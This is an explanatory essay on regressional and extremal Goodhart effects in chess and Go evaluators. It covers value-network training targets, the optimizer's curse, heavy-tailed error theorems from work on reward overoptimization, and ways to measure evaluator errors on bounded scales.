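# Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects in the errors of Go and chess evaluators

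## What does a game evaluator estimate, and what are the two Goodhart effects?

A chess or Go engine is a program that picks its moves by looking ahead. It can't look ahead to the end of the game, so it stops somewhere along each line of play and passes the position to an evaluator, a function that gives the position a number without searching further. Evaluators are now usually neural networks. The engine then heads for the positions with the highest numbers, though some of those numbers are wrong.

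Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure which tracks a goal well tends to stop doing so once someone optimises for the measure. Engines optimise heavily for their evaluator's number, so people who study optimisation expect this problem to affect them. On the best hardware, Stockfish, an open-source engine that regularly wins the computer championships, searches more than 500 million chess positions a second. If the evaluator badly overrates a few positions, a search for high ratings should find them, and a longer search should find more.

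Yet longer searches usually make engines play better. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, records a 1,000-game match between two copies of the program. One copy had eight minutes per game plus 4.8 seconds a move, and the other had an eighth of that. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5. The test is old, and both copies used the same evaluator, so they shared any errors in it. Still, if extra search mainly found bad positions that the evaluator overrated, the copy with more time should have lost far more than five games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) found that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, also grew stronger with more thinking time.

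So either the flaws are a harmless kind, or they are rare in the positions engines search, or something in the search corrects for them. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know what the evaluator's number is supposed to measure.

### The true value and the training target

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and chance plays no part, so every position has a true value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there on. The rules settle the value of a finished game. We can then work backwards, since each earlier position is worth whatever the best available move leads to. Nobody can carry out this calculation for the full games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper on DeepMind's AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves per position over 80 moves for chess, and about 250 over 150 for Go.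 That makes roughly 10^123 possible sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go. Most specialists think the opening position in chess is a draw, but nobody has proved it.

The true value of a chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. In Go, the second player normally receives 7.5 points of compensation, and the half point rules out draws, leaving only wins and losses. Neither scale includes "slightly better for White". A grandmaster who uses the phrase means something closer to White's chances against a fallible opponent, and a value network, the kind of evaluator AlphaZero uses, estimates much the same thing.

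The reason lies in the training. For AlphaGo, the DeepMind team let a policy network (a network that proposes moves) play 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and labelled it +1 or −1 depending on who won. They then adjusted the value network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the label. They had first trained it on many positions from each game in a smaller set of human games. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share a label, so the network memorised the results: its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. With one position per game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

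If the training players win 70 of 100 games from positions that the network cannot tell apart, the single output with the smallest total squared error is 0.4, the average of seventy +1s and thirty −1s. A network that learns well therefore converges on the average result of the training games, given the position. AlphaZero is trained the same way, with 0 for a draw. Each game contributes only one result, which Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes as "a noisy binary win or loss". The main run of Wu's program KataGo, an open-source Go engine, drew about 241 million training samples from only 4.2 million games.

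There are thus two targets, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. One is the true value. The other is the expected result between the particular players who made the training data. The AlphaGo team were explicit about the substitution: they wanted the value under perfect play and settled for the value under their strongest policy. An evaluator's error, meaning its estimate minus the true value, then splits into two parts:

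error = (estimate − expected result between the training players) + (expected result − true value)

More data and a bigger network reduce the first part of the error but not the second. For example, a group of stones in a Go position might survive only if its owner finds one difficult sequence. If the training players miss it nine times in ten, the attacker wins 90% of the training games, and a network that has learned its target perfectly outputs +0.8 for the attacker. But the defender has a forced win, so the true value is −1 and the error is +1.8, close to the largest that the scale allows. This error is systematic, so every network that learns from those players will tend to make it, and averaging several of them won't help.

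The size of the gap generally depends on who the training players were. AlphaGo's were policy networks that played without search. They won 85% of games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, but were much weaker than AlphaGo itself. KataGo's training players searched lightly. They built a tree of 600 positions on a quarter of their turns and a tree of 100 on the rest, and these sizes later rose to 1,000 and 200. Wu deliberately kept the searches small because a fixed amount of computing then yields more games. For training the value output, having more games is probably worth the slightly lower quality. He accepted a somewhat larger second part of the split above to make the first part smaller.

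The second part does seem to reduce playing strength. AlphaGo played better when its value network's target came from its stronger policy network than when it came from the weaker one that imitated humans. Self-play also narrows the gap over time, because each round of training produces better players, whose games make better labels. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned without human games, in these terms. But this works only for positions that the players reach, because self-play produces no labels for the others.

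Stockfish's evaluator is one step further away, because its immediate target is another evaluator's estimate. For version 19, released in September 2026, the Stockfish developers trained it on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish's evaluator can therefore inherit that network's mistakes as well as add its own.

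### Win probabilities, values and centipawns

Engines report estimates in different units. A Go engine can give a win probability between 0 and 1. AlphaZero's scale runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a Go win probability of 0.8 becomes 0.6. In chess, AlphaZero's number is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so 0 may mean a certain draw or a position that each side wins half the time. Seminar notes from the University at Buffalo use the expected score instead, which is the win probability plus half the draw probability. It carries the same information as AlphaZero's number, on a scale from 0 to 1.

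Chess engines traditionally evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which once corresponded fairly literally to material but no longer do. Stockfish now sets its scale so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning when the engine plays itself at one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds a move, while 0.00 means an almost certain draw. Losses from +1.00 are very rare, so the expected score there is about 75%. Lichess, a chess site for human players, converts centipawns to expected scores with a much flatter curve. A post on its forum, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, compares the two. Under the Lichess formula, +1.00 gives an expected score of only 59%, and it takes about +3.00 to reach 75%. Both curves are valid because they describe expected results between different players.

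The centipawn scale also mixes estimates with proofs. When Stockfish's search reaches a position that a tablebase (a database of true values for all positions with few pieces) lists as won, the engine reports a score near 200 pawns. Centipawn scores need not have a fixed relation to winning chances either. According to the Buffalo notes, a program can stretch or squeeze its scores in any way that preserves the ranking of moves. This doesn't affect which move it chooses, but it changes the apparent size of an error. If a position is already winning, an overestimate of eight pawns may be a tiny error in win probability. Errors below are on the scale from −1 to +1 unless another unit is given.

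### Two ways of searching

Minimax search goes through the engine's moves, the opponent's replies, the engine's answers to those, and so on to some depth, and applies the evaluator to the positions at the end. It then works back up, taking the maximum at the engine's turns and the minimum at the opponent's, on the assumption that each side chooses its best move. The result is the evaluator's number for a single position, the one at the end of that line of best play. A full search of this kind gets no deeper than eight or ten half-moves even at millions of positions a second, so Stockfish prunes lines that look poor and returns to some of them in a later, deeper pass. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 follows roughly 1.5 moves per position, where 20 to 40 are legal. Because of this pruning, it sometimes overlooks short forced mates that a full search would have found.

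Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the method of AlphaGo, AlphaZero and KataGo, grows its tree one position at a time. Each pass through the tree, called a visit, starts at the current position and favours moves that have a high average value so far, a high probability under the policy, or few visits. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the engine adds the position, evaluates it and uses the result to update the average value of every move on the path. A move's value is therefore an average over many positions. After the search, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. In chess, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for the 2016 version of Stockfish, but still beat it with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

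### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Both searches select for high estimates. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how selection affects the relation between an estimate and what it estimates. In its setup, someone wants a high value of a goal, can see only a proxy for it, and keeps the options whose proxy value exceeds some threshold. For an engine, the goal is the true value and the proxy is the estimate. The paper, which builds on an earlier list by Garrabrant, distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects.

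In the regressional case, the proxy equals the goal plus noise. An option with a very high proxy value probably has both a high goal value and some lucky noise, so one should expect the goal to fall short of the proxy. Suppose a chess engine compares thirty moves that all lead to a draw, and the evaluator's estimates are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the thirty will be about +0.2 on average, so the engine will report a small advantage that isn't there. The chosen position is not unusual, and the choice does no harm here because every move draws. The effect does harm when noise ranks a losing move above a drawing one. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is the mildest of the four Goodhart effects. Picking the highest estimate remains the best policy, at least while large errors are rare enough,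 a condition that can be made fairly precise mathematically.

Extremal effects occur when strong selection leads into unusual cases, where the estimate no longer tracks the goal as it did in ordinary ones. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The evaluator may be a simplification that was accurate enough over the range where it was learned but becomes inaccurate outside it. Or the relationship between the estimate and the goal may itself change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for.

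In a chess position by the mathematician Roger Penrose, White has a king and four pawns. Black has far more material, including three bishops, but a wall of pawns shuts in every black piece except the bishops, which all stand on squares of one colour and cannot give checkmate alone. ChessBase's *a chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* reported that the puzzle's makers built it to confound computers. Penrose's explanation, in Futility Closet's *black and white 256* (2020), is that the game is a draw if both sides play well, whereas the engine Fritz, looking 20 moves ahead, rated Black as winning. Counting material is an excellent guide in ordinary positions, but most of the material in this one can't move.

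*Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on AlphaZero-style chess, tests engines on variants of the puzzle and calls some of these variants out of distribution because normal play would not produce so many bishops. Stockfish correctly evaluated a variant that leaves Black one bishop as a draw, so the size of the surplus seems to matter. The example should not be given too much weight, for two reasons. First, the position was composed by a person, not found by a search. Second, a wrong evaluation does not necessarily lead to a wrong move. In *Penrose Puzzle*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, Dann Corbit guessed that every strong engine would misjudge the position but still draw it.

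A more common relative of Penrose's position is the fortress, a set-up that the weaker side can hold forever despite being well behind in material. A search can reach a fortress without anyone composing the position. An engine choosing between a modest but real advantage and an extra rook against an unbreakable fortress will take the rook if its evaluator generally scores an extra rook as winning. Stockfish's developers evidently still consider this a problem, since they list better evaluation of fortresses among the improvements in version 18, from January 2026.

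Causal effects arise when someone changes the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. In chess, masters mostly sacrifice their queen when doing so wins, so an evaluator that learned only from master games might rate a pointless sacrifice highly. Self-play partly corrects this, because a program that tries such sacrifices loses and learns from the losses. Adversarial effects matter in a two-player game because the opponent chooses half the moves and can steer towards positions the evaluator gets wrong, which is another way for regressional and extremal effects to arise.

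How fast the probability of an error falls with its size is a separate property of an evaluator from whether its errors depend on the kind of position, and measuring one does not establish the other. Regressional effects can therefore involve large errors, and extremal effects can involve moderate ones. An evaluator could make rare, enormous errors scattered at random over every sort of position, with no unusual region for a search to end up in. Another could make moderate errors only in blocked positions, and an engine that steers toward blocked positions would meet those errors in game after game.

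## When does choosing the highest estimate still raise the true value?

As selection for high estimates gets stricter, the true value can keep rising, or it can rise for a while and then fall back to where it started. Which happens depends on how fast the probability of an error falls with its size, and on whether the error is related to the true value. The unrelated case comes first because its mathematics is easiest.

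We write U for the estimate, V for the true value and X for the error, U − V, so U = V + X by definition. We assume that V and X are independent, meaning that a candidate's true value gives no information about the evaluator's error on it. We also let V be any number for now, although a chess position has only three possible true values.

### Normal errors

Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. A candidate arrives with the estimate u. Its true value could be any v, provided the error was u − v, and the probability density of each such combination is proportional to

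exp(−v² / 2Var(V)) × exp(−(u − v)² / 2Var(X))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. As a function of v this is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak. The peak is the point where v/Var(V) = (u − v)/Var(X), and solving for v gives

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The left side is the expected true value, given that the estimate is u. If true values have a standard deviation of 1 and errors a standard deviation of 0.5, the fraction on the right is 1/1.25, or 0.8. A candidate rated 2 is then worth 1.6 on average, and the other 0.4 is error. A candidate rated 4 is worth 3.2 on average. Statisticians call this reduction "shrinkage", and it is the regressional Goodhart effect in its simplest form. The shortfall grows with the estimate, but the expected true value also rises linearly.

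Best-of-n selection draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest estimate. The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) averages 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) quotes the classical upper bound on this average, √(2 ln n), which holds for any n and is close to the average when n is very large. The estimates in our example have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12, so the winning estimates average 1.72, 2.80 and 3.62. Multiplying by 0.8 gives average true values of about 1.4, 2.2 and 2.9. The average true value keeps rising with n, though each tenfold increase in candidates adds a bit less than the one before.

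### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this shortfall in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. They call this the optimizer's curse. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

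The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. In a *Correction to* the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that the curse weakens more slowly than they had first found, because their simulation had contained a mistake. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation of noise apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 originally reported, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the average shortfall drops to 0.07 and the success rate rises to 98%.

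Choosing the option with the highest estimate is still best when all the estimates are equally noisy. The formula then multiplies every estimate by the same fraction, so the option with the highest estimate also has the highest expected true value, even though that value is lower than the estimate.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the move with the highest estimate may not have the highest expected true value. For example, if moves are drawn from a population of true values with standard deviation 1, the formula gives an expected true value of 1.0 × 1/2 = 0.5 for a move that leads to a sharp position with an estimate of 1.0 and a noise level of 1. For a move that leads to a quiet position with an estimate of 0.8 and a noise level of 0.25, it gives 0.8 × 1/1.0625, or about 0.75. An engine that compares raw estimates would still play the sharp move.

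Noisy options therefore win too often, and the problem grows with the number of options. Suppose ten moves are equally good, and the evaluator's noise is four times as large for one of them as for the other nine. Choosing at random would pick the noisy move 10% of the time. Choosing the highest estimate picks it about 36% of the time, because a moderately lucky error on that move is enough to beat the luckiest of the other nine. The noisy move also ranks last too often, but that goes unnoticed. Smith and Winkler correct for the noise by shrinking each estimate by its own amount before comparing them. They use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as draws from a common population. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a paper published a year after theirs used the same method.

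### Light and heavy tails

These results depend heavily on the fact that very large normal errors hardly ever occur. A normal error that has already reached 4 standard deviations has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 5. If the probability of an error exceeding x instead falls as 1/x³, the chance that it exceeds the next unit rises with its size. An error that has exceeded 4 has a 51% chance of exceeding 5, and one that has exceeded 40 has a 93% chance of exceeding 41.

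The formal definition compares the tail with an exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper mainly about training language models on learned rewards, call a distribution heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential, even a very slow one. It is light-tailed if that probability falls at least as fast as some exponential. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. The lognormal distribution, Student's t-distribution and any distribution whose tail decays as a power of x are heavy-tailed. Only the right-hand tail matters when choosing the highest estimate, since a huge underestimate only keeps a candidate from being chosen.

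The two kinds of tail produce large sums in different ways. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, 2023), an essay that preceded the paper, explains this by comparing the ways V and X could add up to a high estimate. Suppose both are standard normal and the estimate is 6. The combination 3 + 3 has a density proportional to exp(−9/2 − 9/2), or e^−9, while 6 + 0 has exp(−36/2), or e^−18. The even split is about 8,000 times as likely. Because the exponent squares each part, one very large part is much less likely than two medium ones, so a high estimate usually comes from a fairly good candidate with fairly good luck.

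Now suppose the densities of the true value and the error are both proportional to exp(−√|x|), a heavy-tailed example from the essay. For a total of 600, an even split gives an exponent of −2 × √300 = −34.6, while a one-sided split gives −√600 = −24.5, making the one-sided split about 25,000 times as likely. The square root grows more slowly at larger values, so raising one part from 300 to 600 reduces the density by a smaller factor than raising the other from 0 to 300. A very high estimate therefore comes almost entirely from either the true value or the error, and it comes from the error if errors have the heavier tail.

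### Two theorems about strict selection

Kwa and colleagues formalized this idea in two theorems. Both assume that someone accepts a candidate only if its estimate reaches a threshold t, and both describe how the average true value of accepted candidates behaves as t rises without limit. Best-of-n behaves similarly, with a threshold that rises slowly as n grows.

Their Theorem 5 gives the bad outcome. It needs four conditions:

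- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean. (The proof also assumes that V has a probability density, which they suspect is unnecessary.)
- X is subexponential, which means that for two independent draws X₁ and X₂ from the error distribution, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows.
- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than the tail of X: for some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

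Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] tends to E[V]. The accepted candidates end up no better than candidates picked at random.

Subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that, for large x, the sum of two independent draws exceeds x about twice as often as a single draw does. That is also about how often at least one of the two draws exceeds x, so when the sum exceeds x, it is again nearly always because one draw exceeded x by itself.

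The proof sorts accepted candidates by their true value. Those with extremely low true values were rare to begin with, and they needed even larger errors than the rest. Those with extremely high true values are also too rare to matter, because a large V is much less likely than a large X. Candidates with moderately large V and X are rare for the same reason. The remaining candidates have true values that are small compared with t. To be accepted, one with a true value of 1 needs an error of t − 1, and one with a true value of −1 needs t + 1. The tail of X is so flat near t that these two errors are almost equally likely, so passing the threshold gives almost no information about V.

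Theorem 6 gives the good outcome:

- V and X are independent.
- P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows.
- V has a finite mean and no upper bound.

Then E[V | X + V > t] tends to infinity. For any level c, candidates worth less than c need an error above t − c to be accepted, while those worth more than c + 1 can be accepted with an error one unit smaller. When t is large, the smaller error is far more likely, so the share of accepted candidates worth less than c falls toward zero as t grows.

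The second condition of Theorem 6 is stricter than light-tailedness. An exponential error, which is light-tailed in the loose sense, fails it because the ratio settles at a constant instead of falling to 0. Theorem 5 doesn't cover exponential errors either, but a direct calculation is possible when true values are normal. If V is standard normal and the error is exponential with standard deviation 0.5, stricter selection raises the average true value until it levels off at 2, so light tails in the loose sense don't guarantee unlimited improvement.

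Heavy-tailed errors are harmless if the true values have a tail that is heavier still by a similar margin. V and X then swap places in Theorem 5, and selection leaves the error, rather than the true value, at its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also proved that the tail of the error determines whether selection still helps. They tracked the correlation between goal and measure as selection gets stricter, and distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

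A limit doesn't show how many candidates it takes for selection to start failing, so Kwa and colleagues also ran best-of-n on artificial data, with n from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials at each n. True values had a standard deviation of 2 and errors a standard deviation of 1, except for one error distribution with infinite variance. With normal errors, the true value of the chosen candidate kept rising over the whole range. They also paired three heavy-tailed error distributions with two distributions of true values. In five of these six combinations, the true value rose at first and began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 candidates. In the sixth, it peaked much later. The infinite-variance errors were so extreme that selection never helped. In the other cases, most of the variation in the estimates came from the true values, and someone choosing among ten candidates would have seen no sign of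 a decline.

### A worked example with rare large errors

In the earlier best-of-n example, a few large errors would be enough to determine which candidate is chosen. Suppose V is still normal with standard deviation 1 and X is still normal with standard deviation 0.5, except that 1% of candidates instead have an error drawn uniformly between 10 and 1,000. No ordinary candidate comes close to an estimate of 10, so if the sample contains any of these outliers, one of them has the highest estimate.

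With 10 candidates, the chance of no outlier is 0.99^10, or about 90%. In that case the winner is worth 1.38, as before. Otherwise it is worth about 0, the average for a random candidate. The winner's average true value is therefore 0.90 × 1.38, or about 1.2. With 100 candidates, the chance of no outlier falls to 37%, and the average true value is 0.37 × 2.24, or about 0.8. With 1,000 candidates, an outlier is practically certain, and the average true value is about 0. The best sample size is a little over 20, where the average true value reaches 1.37. Beyond that point, optimizing the proxy further lowers the true value, which is called overoptimization.

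Whether selection favors higher true values among the outliers depends on how much their errors differ. A sample of 1,000 contains about ten outliers, and the top two errors are typically some 90 units apart. True values vary by only a few units, so they have almost no effect on which outlier has the highest estimate. If every outlier instead has an error of exactly 100, the errors cancel and the outlier with the highest true value is chosen, as if the sample contained only outliers.

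| Candidates | Normal errors only | 1% with errors from 10 to 1,000 | 1% with an error of exactly 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

Each entry is the average true value of the winning candidate. In the last column, the true value dips to about 0.8 at around 200 candidates, when samples often contain just one or two outliers, and then recovers. At 100,000 candidates, the procedure is in effect discarding 99% of the sample and picking the highest estimate among the remaining 1,000.

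The values in the middle column also recover, but very late. The errors there can't exceed 1,000, so they are formally light-tailed and Theorem 6 applies. With 100,000 candidates, enough have errors near the maximum that differences in true value affect the choice again. The results up to 10,000 candidates would not have suggested this recovery. An error distribution can behave as though it were heavy-tailed for any practical amount of selection without meeting the definition. The result depends on the range of errors that the selection reaches.

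Chess fortresses illustrate the difference between the last two columns. If an evaluator overrates every position in a fortress by the same amount, the error can lead the engine to enter the fortress, but once inside, the engine can still distinguish better positions from worse ones. If the overestimates vary wildly from one position to the next, the engine's choices inside the fortress are also close to random.

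### When the error depends on the true value

Everything so far except the fortress example assumed that the evaluator's error is independent of the position's true value. For game evaluators this is false, most obviously because an evaluator can't overrate a won position on a scale that stops at +1. How much this matters depends on how the error varies with the true value.

If the error is independent of the true value V, selecting estimates above a threshold t does not lower the average of V. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to Thomas and Kwa's essay, gives a short proof. For any fixed error x, an estimate passes the threshold when V is at least t − x, and the average of V above a cut-off is never lower than its overall average. This holds for every x, so it holds for any mixture of errors. A commenter on the essay objected to calling an outcome "catastrophic"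 when it is merely as bad as not optimising. Thomas and Kwa replied that they were referring to "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, where a network loses a skill altogether.

If errors can depend on the true value, choosing the highest estimate can do worse than choosing at random, even when the evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality. The appendix constructs such a case, and a simpler example works on the same principle. Suppose 1% of candidates are disasters with a true value of −10, and the evaluator overrates or underrates each disaster by 100 points with equal probability but rates everything else correctly. Its errors average zero in both groups. But a sample of 1,000 will contain about five disasters rated +90, and the chooser will take one of them. A random pick would lose about 0.1 on average instead of 10.

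Kwa and colleagues describe a less contrived case, in which making an evaluator more accurate makes it far worse at picking candidates. Let V be standard normal, and start with errors that are independent of V and have a standard deviation of 2. The shrinkage fraction is 1/5, so a candidate rated 20 has an expected true value of 4, and by Theorem 6 the gain has no limit. Now remove the error for every candidate whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1. A candidate rated 20 is then either worth exactly 20 or a mediocre candidate with an error of about 19. Both are extremely rare, but a true value twenty standard deviations from the mean is far rarer than an error of nine or ten standard deviations, so the top of the list consists of mediocre candidates. The paper gives the limit of the expected true value as 0. The correct limit is 1, because mediocre candidates close to 1 need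 a slightly smaller error than the others, and with normal errors this small advantage becomes decisive at high thresholds. Better accuracy on the best candidates still turns an unlimited gain into one that stops at 1, because good candidates in the original set-up reached the top partly through lucky errors of their own.

Something similar could easily arise in a game, where positions are won or not won and the estimates of the two groups need not spread equally. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out the mathematics for language models that answer questions with checkable answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest score among the correct answers beats the highest score among the wrong ones. Let both groups have normal scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct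 and wrong answers. The highest correct score is then roughly μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n), and the highest wrong score follows the same pattern. Averages dominate when n is small, and spreads dominate when it is large. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers spread more widely, selection helps at first, and then its success rate falls towards zero. Yano and colleagues put the crossover near

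n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² )

The crossover only roughly indicates the best number of candidates, but it shows how sensitive the outcome is to the spread of the wrong answers' scores. With a gap of 1 between the means and standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, it comes at about 7 candidates. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, it comes at about 3,000. Every distribution here is normal, so finding that scores have light tails would not rule out the problem.

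Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that when the error depends on the true value, selecting for high estimates can do more harm if the error has a lighter tail. In their example, the true value is never negative and averages 1, and the error tends to be large when the true value is small. If the probability that the error exceeds x falls as 1/x, candidates rated above 100 have an average true value of about 0.01. If it falls as 1/x², the average is about 0.0001. Both tails are heavy, but with the lighter one, the average true value falls toward zero faster as the rating rises, because an error of a given size is stronger evidence that the true value is near zero.

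Dependence can also help, and a well-trained value network is probably an instance. For normal goals and errors that vary together, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the expected true value above a high threshold t is approximately

t × (Var(V) + C) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2C)

where C is the covariance of true value and error, which is negative if the evaluator tends to underrate good candidates and overrate bad ones. Their result assumes that true values vary more than errors do. With C = 0, the fraction is the shrinkage fraction from before. Now recall that a network trained on squared error learns to output the average result of the positions it can't tell apart. Such a network is cautious. It pulls its estimates towards the middle, so it underrates the best positions and overrates the worst. If Var(V) is 1 and the network accounts for 80% of it, then Var(X) is 0.2 and C is −0.2, and the fraction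 comes to exactly 1. The network has already done its own shrinking, and positions that it rates at 0.6 really do score 0.6 on average.

A perfectly trained value network should show no optimizer's curse, at least when someone samples its training positions at random and keeps the highest rated. This holds only for the average result of games between the training players, which can differ from the true value. It also requires positions to occur in the same proportions as in training, so it can fail when a search gathers unusual positions.

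The strongest criticism of the additive model starts from this last difficulty. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's essay found it implausible that errors behave like independent noise. The reviewer argued that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. Smiles on human-looking faces are ordinarily good evidence of happy humans, but they would be no evidence at all in a world with far more lifeless replicas than people. Random errors around the true value don't describe that change well, whatever their distribution. Counting material in chess fails in the same way when the position is a fortress.

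The essay called independence a "really strong" assumption that real cases violate. For example, ambitious plans vary more in quality and are also harder to judge. In the discussion, one author still defended independence as a toy model, arguing that whatever tricks a judge into an absurdly high rating, such as persuasive rhetoric, probably has little effect on real quality either way. An author told another commenter that they had set out to model the regressional effect, which led naturally to independence, and that the extremal effect is probably more important overall.

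The defence seems weaker for board games than for persuasive rhetoric. The features that mislead an evaluator in a fortress also make its estimates good elsewhere, and the positions an engine compares in one search often share them. The additive model, however, assumes that each candidate's error is independent of the others. The theorems show that an evaluator with no weak domain can still fail under strong selection if its errors have heavy enough tails, but they can't show that an evaluator with light-tailed errors is safe.

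*Whether or Where?* (2026) offers a way to check an evaluator without assuming independence. It ranks a pool of candidates by score and estimates how true utility changes with rank, up to the highest scores. If utility falls near the top, selection does harm there, whatever the shape of the errors. Only the order of the scores matters, so the choice of centipawn scale would not affect the result. The method does need candidates whose true values are known. The raw correlation between estimate and true value among the top-rated candidates is a poor substitute, because Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that, for normal distributions, it shrinks towards zero even while selection keeps raising the true value.

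## Can an evaluator with a bounded scale have heavy-tailed errors?

A value network's output lies between −1 and 1, and the true value is −1, 0 or 1. The largest possible overestimate is therefore 2 in a lost position and 1 in a drawn one. Since the probability of an overestimate above 2 is zero, every value network has light-tailed errors in the formal sense, even one that rates half of all lost positions as certain wins.

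Switching to centipawns doesn't make the errors formally heavy-tailed, because chess has a finite number of legal positions and so the error has a maximum on any scale. Kwa and colleagues faced the same problem with reward models, networks trained to score a language model's answers, because a network that reads texts up to some maximum length can receive only finitely many of them. They call a distribution "effectively heavy-tailed" if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers.

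They don't say how large is sufficient, which matters for a value network. If a typical error is 0.1, the worst possible error is only 20 times as large. It is also no larger than the gap between a win and a loss, so no error can be far larger than every difference in true value, unlike the errors between 10 and 1,000 in the earlier worked example.

### Three measures that work on a bounded scale

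A curve showing how often the error exceeds each size can replace the formal definition. The table compares normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to errors whose tail falls as 1/x³, scaled so that the two curves agree at 0.1.

| Error above | Normal | Falling as 1/x³ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| 0.8 | about 6 in 10^16 | 0.03% |

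We could not tell these two evaluators apart by testing them on 100 positions. In 10,000 positions, we would expect about 25 errors above 0.4 from the second evaluator and probably none from the first. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the 1/x³ curve is a straight line, while the normal curve bends sharply downwards. Errors on the value scale cannot exceed 2, so the straight line has to end by that point, but it can hold over most of the range that matters.

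The curve is harder to interpret if the errors are measured against the true value. In Go, a position that each side wins half the time should get a rating of 0, and its error is then always +1 or −1. These errors are large, but they reflect justified uncertainty. The curve is more informative when the errors are measured against a better estimate, such as one from a much longer search, or when it covers only positions that the evaluator rates confidently.

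Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, didn't need true values because they compared pairs of estimates that should agree, such as those for a chess position without pawns and the same position rotated. They report how often Leela Chess Zero's two estimates differ by more than 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 1. If two such estimates differ by 0.8, at least one is wrong by 0.4 or more. But a small difference doesn't imply small errors, because an evaluator can make the same mistake twice.

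Another measure is the share of false wins among top-rated positions, such as those rated above 0.95. It needs true values but avoids the problem with level positions, since a rating of 0.95 indicates a nearly certain win. In chess, that rating can mean 95% wins and 5% draws, or 97.5% wins and 2.5% losses. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), a post by the Leela developers, reports that Leela's networks have predicted win, draw and loss probabilities separately since July 2019, so for Leela we could set the threshold on the win probability.

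The remaining option is to measure errors in log-odds. If p is the expected score between 0 and 1, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for an even position and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Centipawns are often close to this. The formula that Lichess uses to turn c centipawns into an expected score simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

so the log-odds are 0.00368c, and one unit is about 272 centipawns. But a truly won position has an expected score of 1 under perfect play, and its log-odds are infinite. Measured against the true value, every error in a won or lost position is then infinite too. Log-odds are only usable for drawn positions, where the true log-odds are 0, or against a reference that is itself an estimate.

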